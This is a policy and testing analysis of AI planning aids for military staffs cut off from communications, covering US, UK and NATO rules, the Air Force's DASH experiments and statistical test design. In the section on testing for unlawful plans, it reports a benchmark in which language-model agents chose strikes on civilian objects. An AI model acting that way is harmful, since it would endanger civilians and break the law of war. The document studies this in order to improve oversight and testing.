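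The directive also requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off and a display that shows the system's status. Many autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development and again before fielding. If the developer later makes substantial changes to the software or the intended mission, the weapon may need a new review.

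The directive does not apply to a typical planning aid, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". COA-GPT, for example, drafts a plan and waits for an officer, so the directive does not cover it. If an officer used that plan to launch a munition that picks its own target, the directive would cover the munition but not COA-GPT.

The directive addresses lost communications, but only for weapons. Its glossary lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the things that can cause failures, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The Department of Defense's 2012 version, which the current one replaced, was more specific. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications link, it was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen.

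The 2023 text of the directive also requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the intended time and area. A planning aid could similarly stop or ask a person when a report its plan depends on has passed its age limit. The directive doesn't require this, but it would be sensible to write it into a contract.

The directive also reprints the Department's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in a 2020 memorandum. They apply to the Department's AI in general, so they cover planning aids. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. A cut-off battalion would need a switch in its command vehicle, because the vendor couldn't turn the system off remotely. The "traceable" principle requires that the people concerned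 have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its data sources be auditable. Both principles are so general that reasonable officers could disagree about whether a particular planning aid satisfies them.

### Is there a gap?

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the exclusion leaves a dangerous gap because decision support shapes lethal decisions even when a person makes the final choice. The directive governs the weapon but not the software that ranked the targets or drafted the courses of action, so software can influence who dies without meeting any of the requirements that a weapon has to meet.

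In their example, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the software for new strike options using only the aircraft already in the area. The software returns a revised plan with a new estimate of civilian harm and a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. A commander and a lawyer then have real authority to decide, but they are choosing among options the software selected and using its estimate of the harm.

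Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that other rules already fill the gap. Commanders are responsible for what they order, targeting procedures govern strikes, and the law of war applies to every attack however the staff planned it. The TigerClaw commander, for example, couldn't excuse shelling a clinic by citing a laptop's recommendation.

Command responsibility is a strong answer to the worry that nobody will be accountable. NSPM-11 reinforces it by placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. But a commander can be accountable for using a tool he had no means of testing. He can't inspect the model's training in the field, and he may not know that its developer never tested it with eight-hour-old data. Holding him responsible gives him a reason to be careful, but he would still lack the information he needs to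 know which risks to guard against.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether targeting procedures help. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but didn't publish. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm and a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

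Targeting doctrine also covers only how the armed forces decide what to fire at. If the aid routes fuel trucks across a weak bridge or fails to show the commander a safer crossing, it hasn't nominated a target, so a procedure for checking targets may never apply.

The law of war is the best part of the reply because it applies to an attack whatever software is used. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more. A local model might be harmless for scheduling ammunition deliveries but dangerous for estimating how many people are in a village. Rules for particular uses can treat these cases differently, which a general rule about AI would not.

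The reply shows that planning aids do not operate in a legal vacuum, but the rules it cites have no equivalent of the directive's detailed duties to test the system, show its status and review major changes before fielding. Extending the whole directive to planning aids would go too far, because a program that counts pallets does not need approval from two under secretaries. A better dividing line would be whether an aid's output feeds into decisions about force, with lighter requirements for all other aids.

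Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding four safeguards to the directive for AI used in targeting: a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, readable records of the model's reasoning, and legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". The first and last would work just as well offline, because the commander can name the person and lawyers can review the software before the unit leaves. Careful review of targets is harder to guarantee when the reviewer can't reach her usual sources. The memo identifies outdated data as a source of error, but none of its proposals deals with lost communications.

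The Department does have softer guidance on responsible AI in a 2021 memo. Its six tenets encourage, among other things, oversight across the Department and "real-time monitoring". KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the memo and a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed the memo's limited force: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

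The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the other projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. But a project team that hasn't decided who will monitor its software over a working link probably hasn't decided how a battalion should monitor it when communications are cut off. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

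### The push for faster adoption

In January 2026 the Department issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon said in a memo that month that the Department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. By June the Pentagon had announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting, NDTV reports, so planning aids are among the tools it wants.

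"Wartime speed" sets no limit on how many days a new model may take to reach a unit, and neither does the White House memorandum. The memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", but sets no deadline for fielding a given model. It did give the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their buying procedures so that they could adopt new models quickly. These duties fall on the heads of departments, so a battalion that fights with an old model because no update can reach it isn't breaking any rule in the memorandum.

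Rapid releases still affect that battalion. If a new model replaces the old one every 30 days, and a staff needs 10 days of practice to learn where a model usually goes wrong, the staff will spend a third of its time with a model it doesn't yet know. With releases every 90 days, the share falls to 11%. A battalion that loses its link at a random moment and stays cut off for 20 days has a two-in-three chance of missing a release under the 30-day schedule. When it reconnects, its neighbour may be using a different model that makes different errors.

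A short break reduces capability only slightly, as explained earlier. The greater danger is losing the link just after an update, when the staff might have only a day's experience with the new model. A unit could reduce this risk by refusing new models for a couple of weeks before an operation, except to fix serious faults. An official who takes "without delay" literally might see that as stalling, so commanders would need clear permission to refuse updates.

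Another clause of the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The clause seems to be aimed mainly at vendors such as Anthropic, but read literally, it also covers an enemy who jams the link to a cloud-based planning aid. Agencies could comply by giving the unit a local model or by making sure that the unit doesn't depend on the aid. The memorandum mentions neither planning aids nor lost communications, so this reading is plausible but untested.

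The same clause calls for "controllable" systems, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. When the link is down, the battalion staff must do this themselves. They can watch the aid's operation on their screen but can't see what happened to the units that followed the plan.

### Congress

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law through which Congress sets defence policy, provides for a team drawn from across the Department to assess and oversee AI models. The team is to develop a standard framework for assessing them, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The framework could cover planning aids, since it concerns models and isn't limited to weapons. Its usefulness to a cut-off unit will depend on whether the team examines what happens to a model's advice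 when the model stops receiving data.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 was still pending in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports uncertain congressional support for a new autonomous warfare command, which is a separate question from how staffs should check planning software.

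Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and some urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might be enough time to stop a missile, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who needs an hour to check 30 hard claims. Rules for planning aids would have to guarantee much more time for review, or require staff to complete particular checks however long they take.

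Its other main proposal would suit planning aids better. Before winning a contract, a company would have to show that its system meets standards for robustness and oversight, and supply a "model card" listing the system's known failures and appropriate uses. A staff could print the card and take it along. If the TigerClaw officers read on it that the aid handles river crossings badly or has never worked with data more than an hour old, they would know which parts of its plans to check first.

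The group also recognizes that lost communications make such rules hard to write. It calls jammed environments the strongest operational case for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs a link may be useless there. Mistakes are also hardest to stop there. A planning aid is less dangerous in this respect because a person still has to approve its plan, though with fewer sources to check it against.

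### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's JSP 936 applies more directly to planning aids because it covers course-of-action tools, and it binds Ministry of Defence personnel. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context, as The Cove reports.

When the link fails, British officers could read those phrases as justifying less oversight, because the staff can no longer consult anybody, or as requiring more, because the aid's data is ageing and its plans deserve less trust. The second reading makes more sense, since oversight exists to catch errors and errors have become more likely. A unit shouldn't leave the choice to whoever is on duty. It could specify beforehand which checks the staff must finish offline and which kinds of plan they must reject if they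 can't finish them.

NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Because they are commitments among allies, they would normally apply to a captain through her own country's policies and orders, so the rules can differ within a single brigade. If a British battalion shares a plan with TigerClaw, the British staff has to label the parts that AI produced. TigerClaw's officers should ask for those labels and keep them, because a label may be their only sign that two apparently independent plans came from the same model.

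Little is reliably known about how China's armed forces want officers to use or check AI command aids. The White House memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it names no country, gives no evidence, and makes the claim while arguing for faster American adoption. The claim may be true, but it's a poor basis for predicting what a Chinese staff does when its own links fail. The TigerClaw commander's duties to civilians don't depend on how his enemy behaves.

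### What the law asks of a commander

Two duties under international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, matter most here. A commander must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must refrain from an attack that would break the proportionality rule explained earlier, under which only a concrete and direct military advantage counts. "Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. These duties are part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

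In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, says that humans using decision-support software must still make the legal determinations themselves. It holds that technical indicators can never substitute for the judgement the law demands. Commanders may use software to inform that judgement, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed software could help them consider more of the available information. But it thinks that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to be enough. The ICRC doesn't make law and courts don't have to follow its opinions, but those opinions rest on customary duties that bind commanders.

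The ICRC recommends designing these systems so that users can check an output against another source. A headquarters that is cut off usually still has other sources. It can check the aid's estimate of civilian harm against the reports behind it, a scout with binoculars, or an officer who drove through the village the day before. Offline, following the recommendation means showing the original reports and their times, so that an officer can read them without asking the aid to summarise them again.

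### A six-hour-old picture of a village

Suppose TigerClaw's aid recommends artillery fire at 0500 on an enemy position beside a village. A drone passed over at 2300, just before the link failed, and found the village empty, its 300 residents apparently gone. The aid therefore estimates that the attack will harm no civilians.

That estimate describes the village at 2300. If each resident independently has a chance $q$ of returning in any hour, and those who return stay, the expected number present after $t$ hours is

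$$N(t) = 300\left(1 - (1-q)^t\right).$$

After six hours, an hourly chance of return $q$ of 1% gives about 18 people, 5% gives 79, and 20% gives 221. The aid could calculate this instantly, but nobody in the command vehicle knows the right value of $q$. Families also tend to return together, perhaps because shelling elsewhere drove them back. A more elaborate display that showed "79" instead of "0" might still mislead the commander if he forgot that the number depends on a guess.

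The commander's first job is to find out what he can still learn. Suppose scouts on the near bank could get within sight of the village in 20 minutes. If the enemy isn't firing and the attack can wait, sending them is probably a feasible precaution, and he would struggle to justify relying on the old picture instead. If the enemy position is shelling his tanks, waiting 20 minutes could get people killed and so may not be feasible, and the military advantage of an immediate strike is also greater. His legal position therefore differs between the two cases, even though the aid shows "0" in both.

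Besides looking for people, he could take other precautions, such as using a more precise weapon, firing only at the part of the position farthest from the houses, or planning a route that makes the strike unnecessary. The aid may help if he asks it for alternatives that assume 100 people are in the village. Comparing those with its original plan would show him how much the plan depended on the village being empty.

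A commander may eventually have to decide without a fresh report. The law doesn't require certainty, and lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, not by hindsight. This protects a commander who tried to find out and couldn't, but gives much less protection to one who had scouts nearby and didn't ask them. The commander must weigh the expected harm, including the real possibility that people have come back, against the expected military advantage. No formula can put harm to 79 villagers and the value of destroying one enemy artillery position on the same scale.

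The ICRC also asks armed forces to preserve enough time for human deliberation, and cites US Army guidance that treats "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Waiting helps a cut-off unit only if someone uses the time to observe, because without new reports the unit's information gets more out of date.

After he approves the strike, the law still requires him to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the scouts see families in the street at 0455, they need a way to stop the guns, and by then the battalion may have lost contact with the battery. He can prepare for this by ordering the guns to fire only after an observer with a view of the village gives an agreed signal. If the signal fails, the guns won't fire and he might lose the military advantage he wanted, so he should decide in advance whether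 the plan can succeed without them.

Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians during military operations, including movements in which the aid proposes no strike. A route that sends 60 vehicles down the only road out of a village could trap people trying to leave, and a staff that checks only the target list would miss that risk.

### The texts compared

| Text | Date | Coverage of planning aids | What it offers when the link fails |
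|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | January 2023; update ordered in June 2026 | Excludes systems that are not weapons | No rule for planning aids; lists degraded communications as a cause of weapon failure |
| US AI ethical principles | February 2020 | The Department's AI in general | People must be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| US responsible AI memo | 2021 | AI projects in general, as guidance | Encourages real-time monitoring, which the unit would have to do itself |
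| US joint targeting doctrine | April 2026 | AI used in targeting | Unpublished |
| US AI strategy | January 2026 | An "AI-first" force | Faster adoption, which can't help a unit until it reconnects |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | National security AI in general; no mention of planning aids | No mention of lost communications; no adversary should be able to prevent a system's use |
| US NDAA, section 1533 | Fiscal 2026 | AI models in general | A standard assessment framework, which could include offline performance |
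| UK JSP 936, version 1.1 | November 2024 | Explicitly covers course-of-action tools | The general standard of appropriate human oversight |
| NATO principles | October 2021, revised July 2024 | Defence AI in general | The general standard of judgement, care and human responsibility |
| Law of war | Customary law | Binds the people who plan and decide attacks, whatever tools they use | Feasible precautions with the sources still available, and a human judgement of proportionality |

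## How planning aids are tested for cut-off conditions

None of these rules sets a standard for how well a planning aid must work once the link is down. Testers could develop one by giving a staff the aid, cutting the link, and counting how many bad plans become orders. The US armed forces have a system for testing new equipment, but their manual on AI does not cover the kinds of AI that many planning aids use. The office that oversees this testing has about half the civilian posts it had in early 2025.

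### What the US rules require

Testing has three stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the software meets its specification, mostly in a laboratory. They could unplug the network cable, for instance, and see whether the aid switches to its local model and warns the user. In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the aid try to do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. The third stage is monitoring after units receive the aid, which is needed because the enemy, the data and the software all change.

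The methods for the first stage are unsettled. The Department of Defense's developmental testers have a handbook, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but they acknowledge on their web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rule for operational testing. It requires trained operators to use the system in "contested, congested, and constrained" environments, and it lists threats in the electromagnetic spectrum and deliberate interference with wireless signals. An aid that depends on radio should therefore be tested under jamming before units receive it. But the instruction repeatedly adds "as applicable", and it doesn't specify how long a link should stay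 down or what staff should still be able to do without it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI, and several would suit planning aids for a cut-off battalion. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developer never sees and that allows for false inputs and situations unlike those in the training data. They must consider whether compressing a model for different hardware changes its performance, which is a concern when engineers round a model's numbers to fit it on a laptop. They must also support ways for a fielded system to raise an alert, disengage, or go back to an earlier version or a safer mode.

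The manual also requires testers to measure how often the system does its task correctly, how fast it responds, and how well users can predict and interpret its behaviour, including when it is outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. For a planning aid, that means testing the officers who review its plans along with the software.

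However, the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, though the Department will update it when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore does not apply to COA-GPT, which uses a language model, or to the plan-searching mode of AGAMOTTO, which uses reinforcement learning. If the Department buys such an aid through its usual acquisition system, the general instruction still applies, so the aid should be tested under jamming. But the testers would have no binding list of what to measure about the AI or the people reviewing its work.

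The manual calls for simulations of "degraded states" but doesn't mention lost communications. It also tells testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which happens when the data a model receives stop resembling the data it learned from. When an aid is cut off, however, its map of enemy positions stops updating while the enemy moves, so a drift detector that watches only the incoming data may find nothing unusual. A test for cut-off conditions therefore has to compare the aid's picture with the real situation on the ground.

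The main help with assessing generative AI comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a set of assessments for project leaders, with 33 tools added for the risks of generative AI and a guide to deciding whether generative AI suits the job. A unit that expects to lose its link may sometimes need only a spreadsheet. The toolkit is a technical resource that project leaders can use on their own projects, and it can't replace an independent test with soldiers.

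### The testing office after the cuts

Each service runs its own operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) selects programmes for closer oversight and reports on them independently. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

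The office has since recovered some of its posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessments group has nine of its former ten posts, but the land warfare group, which an Army planning aid would most naturally fall under, went from 19 posts to four and then only to five. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

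GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but it found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

Software that the Pentagon wants quickly is especially likely to miss this oversight. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track acquisition programmes, but its list included only 15 of them by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Army may still test a planning aid thoroughly if it isn't on the list, but no independent office would check that test.

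Outsiders can also see less of the results. The office has moved its annual reports, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. A defence official justified the move by citing the risk that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, because an enemy who read that an aid fails after two hours without a link would know how long to jam. But a battalion's officers need that fact even more than the enemy does, so they should receive the test results with the aid, whether or not the public can see them.

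The CDAO's responsible AI work is also behind. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### Machines against human planners

The best-known experiments on military planning software are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, in April 2025, operators and software developers worked together for two weeks to build small programs for managing air battles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

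The second measured speed and volume. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people did, with comparable accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

The software produced roughly 300 solutions per problem. Even at two minutes each, a reviewer would need ten hours to check the solutions to a single problem. In one case only 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says one adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. A staff with no link can't check 300 options and would be much better off with three good ones.

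The third experiment, in September 2025, is the one that made headlines. Software from six companies and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports these results:

| Planner | Time to produce courses of action | Viable and tactically valid |
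|---|---|---|
| Best software | Under one minute | 97% |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The result is impressive, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best of the six tools against the people as a group. The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged which plans were valid. The accounts don't report whether its judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans the 97% is based on.

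Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training, and one was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background shortly beforehand. People tended to forget this material under pressure, while the software retained it. The participants also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

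Another of his caveats, and the most important for a cut-off unit, is that the company whose tool scored 97% had prepared the data by hand, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The TigerClaw battalion would have no such team in its command vehicle, where a captain would be working at night from a scout's garbled report and a half-finished spreadsheet. The 97% score reflects performance on clean, complete, current data, which a unit no longer has when it loses its link. The experiment did not test whether officers could pick out the remaining 3%.

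### Jamming in exercises and in combat

Exercises with real radios come closer to battlefield conditions. They showed how networks fail and how units behave when that happens, both at Project Convergence Capstone 6, where the Army used NGC2, and in the wargames in which jamming took away units' shared map. But the public accounts don't include the number of flawed plans a staff approved before and after the link failed, so they offer little evidence on oversight.

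*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Pentagon fielded the Switchblade drone relatively fast, but limited initial testing left it unprepared for jamming and other electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on interviews and Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer. It also reports that the best object-detection models on portable hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. That figure comes from drones and can't be applied to planning software, but it is a good reason to test a planning aid on the laptop that the unit will carry.

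He also reports a case of mistrust during the US Navy's fight with the Houthis in 2024, when a warship captain delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The delay may well have been sensible. Test results for the new version, including its performance without a link, would have given the captain a better basis for the decision.

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report, Daniels (2026) reaches similar conclusions about planning aids and other military AI. Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none, and warns that the technology is advancing faster than the testing, training and lines of authority that troops need. The report's proposals include testing AI in battlefield conditions absent from its training, getting users' complaints to developers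 faster, and settling who holds authority over a system throughout its life.

Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case supported the report, and defence and AI firms stand to gain if the military buys more AI for disconnected use. The Atlantic Council says it kept control of the conclusions. Other evidence also supports the premise that battlefield connections are unreliable, since soldiers at Capstone 6 lost their links even without enemy fire. The funding is a better reason for caution about whether the military should respond to lost connections with more AI or with more practice at working without it.

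Both authors want the Pentagon to improve its testing. Steckler would modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them, arguing that how much soldiers use AI will ultimately depend on whether they trust it.

### Testing for unlawful plans

A fast, feasible plan can still be illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures how often language models choose unlawful or harmful targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted as agents in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations across three regions of the world.

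The benchmark counts strikes on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses. It also scores the chosen strikes for civilian harm, using a measure modelled on the casualty estimates in military doctrine. All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule that attackers must distinguish them from military ones. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average harm score |
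|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

The choice of model affects legal risk, so a unit that swaps one local model for another before deploying should repeat its legal tests. In the benchmark, average harm also rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Tests that use one question at a time, such as *ARMOR 2025*, can't detect that kind of change. A cut-off battalion might use the same aid for two days without outside correction, so its testers should look at the plans from the second night as well as the first.

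Drinkall doesn't claim that the benchmark identifies the correct decision in each crisis or predicts how a system adapted for military use would behave. The three models tested were on the market by 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The benchmark also measures the models' own choices, whereas a planning aid's proposals go to an officer who may reject them. A model that proposes four bad strikes to an alert staff could do less harm than one that proposes a single bad strike to a staff that has stopped checking proposals.

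The benchmark doesn't cover stale data either, but testers could add it easily. They could give an aid two versions of a situation that are identical except that a drone report of an empty village is ten minutes old in the first and six hours old in the second. If the aid estimates zero civilian casualties both times and adds no warning to the second, it is ignoring the age of the report. This test takes a few minutes, and nobody has to decide what the right plan would have been.

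### An adequate test

The instruction and the manual leave the details of a cut-off test to the testers. A good one would put a real staff and its aid through a night of planning, interfere with both, and keep score:

| What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Cut the link at a time nobody has announced | Minutes until the staff notices and changes its way of working |
| Let some reports go stale and falsify others | Bad entries that the staff finds before relying on them |
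| Plant errors in some plans and leave others sound | Errors caught, sound plans rejected, and time taken |
| Give the log to someone who wasn't there | Decisions that she can reconstruct |

The officers must not know in advance when the link will be cut. If they know that it will fail at 0200, they will print the map at 0155, and the test won't show how they handle an unexpected cut. The testers could draw a time at random between 2000 and 0400. They should also vary the kind of failure, because a staff that copes well with a complete outage may do worse on an intermittent link.

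Testers use stale data to see whether officers check the times of reports. They move the imaginary enemy without updating the aid's map, so an officer who reads the times can tell that the map may be out of date. False data tests whether the staff confirm the aid's information elsewhere, so a false entry should have a recent time on it. If the database lists Bridge Bobcat as seen standing ten minutes ago, the staff can find out that it is down only by asking another person.

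The planted errors should cover facts, feasibility, orders, law and the commander's intent, and at least one should be the omission of a good option. Testers should ideally reuse mistakes the aid has actually made, since invented errors may be easier to spot. They should also include sound plans, because otherwise a staff that rejects every plan would get full marks.

Tests of reversion to paper also need a balance of cases where the staff should switch and cases where it should not. Suppose that on ten nights the aid's data become so bad that the staff should switch to paper, and on ten others the link fails but the local model remains useful. A staff that always switches would be right on only half the nights. To score this fairly, the testers have to write down beforehand when the staff should switch.

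To check the records, testers give an outsider only what the battalion saved and ask her to work out who made each decision, when, and on what data. If the testers saw the staff make 40 decisions and she can do this for 34 of them, the record is 85% complete.

These figures are much more useful with a comparison. The staff should plan some nights with the aid connected, some with it cut off and some with no aid at all, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour one condition. Judges should see the plans retyped in one format, without knowing which came from software. DASH's results would have been more convincing with that precaution.

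The testers also need a safety officer who knows the actual conditions and has a working radio, because a false entry planted about a bridge can send a tank into a river. After the test, someone has to remove every false entry from the battalion's database, or the next plan may use one.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the battalion runs its test 30 times and never approves a disastrous plan. The true failure rate could still be quite high. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

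$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 30$ this gives about 9.5%. An aid and staff that fail in nearly one run in ten would still have a 5% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure.

Showing a lower failure rate requires many more runs. To show a rate below 5%, testers need 59 runs without a failure. They need 299 for a rate below 1% and nearly 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If one run fails, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 runs in total.

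At one run a night, 299 runs would take about ten months. If the developer releases a new model every month, the unit would go through ten versions in that time, and the early results would apply to software no longer in use.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose three staffs each do ten of the 30 runs, and results within a staff have a correlation of 0.2, because each has its own strengths and blind spots. The runs are then worth only about

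$$\frac{30}{1 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 11$$

independent ones, and the highest compatible failure rate rises from 9.5% to roughly 24%. Thirty runs with thirty different staffs would be far more informative, as would thirty different scenarios in place of the same river every time.

The staff in the earlier example found six of ten planted errors with the radios on and four of ten with them off. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 43 points either way, so losing the radios may have had no effect. Testers need about 97 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 60% to 40%. A battalion can plant several in one night, which makes this more practical than 299 nights, but errors that the same tired officers review on the same night aren't fully independent either.

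### The cost of realism

One objection to field testing is that no army can afford it. A field exercise needs hundreds of soldiers, their fuel and a training area that other units want. Testing already accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites. Delay can also harm soldiers, since a unit that waits a year for a well-tested aid may have to fight without one during that year.

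Ukraine has gone far in the other direction, cutting its testing and approval of unmanned systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked about the risk of equipment failing at the front, one soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone, because its users can see it crash or miss. A bad plan looks like a good one until the tanks reach the bridge, when it is too late for the battalion to simply stop using it. Many of a planning aid's faults will therefore be found only if someone looks for them.

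Much of the looking is cheap, because the software can be tested without the soldiers. Suppose the aid's database can describe each of TigerClaw's four bridges in four ways: standing or down, with a report that is either fresh or out of date. That makes

$$4^4 = 256$$

possible databases. At the 28 seconds per answer that a 20-billion-number model needed on a MacBook Pro, one laptop could draft a plan for every one of them in about two hours. A program could then list each plan that crosses a bridge marked as down, or uses an old report without a warning. Testers can rehearse link failures on the same bench, and check whether the aid sends a queued order that the commander has cancelled.

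Simulation is also the only safe way to study some events, such as an aid directing artillery at friendly troops. But it reproduces only the failures its designers thought of. If they simulate only jamming that cuts the link, for example, they will miss an enemy who leaves the link up and sends false positions over it. A simulator also cannot show whether a major who has been awake for 30 hours will read a warning in small type.

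Planning aids can also be tested in a setting between the laptop and the field exercise, with a staff planning in a tent from recorded data while someone unplugs the network cable. A session with six officers for six hours takes 36 hours of work, so 30 sessions take 1,080 hours, about a month's work for seven people, and need no tanks or fuel. A few full exercises would then show how well the tent results predict performance in the field. If officers catch 60% of the planted errors in the tent and 35% in the field, the tent sessions overstate how well the staff catches errors in the field.

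The armed forces already pay to send units to training centres, which provide some of the realism that tests need. Under the Department of Defense instruction, testers are to make the most of training and operational exercises and use statistical methods to combine data from different sources. Disconnecting a unit's network at a training centre and planting five errors would cost little more, provided that the unit keeps its logs and every unit plants and scores errors in the same way.

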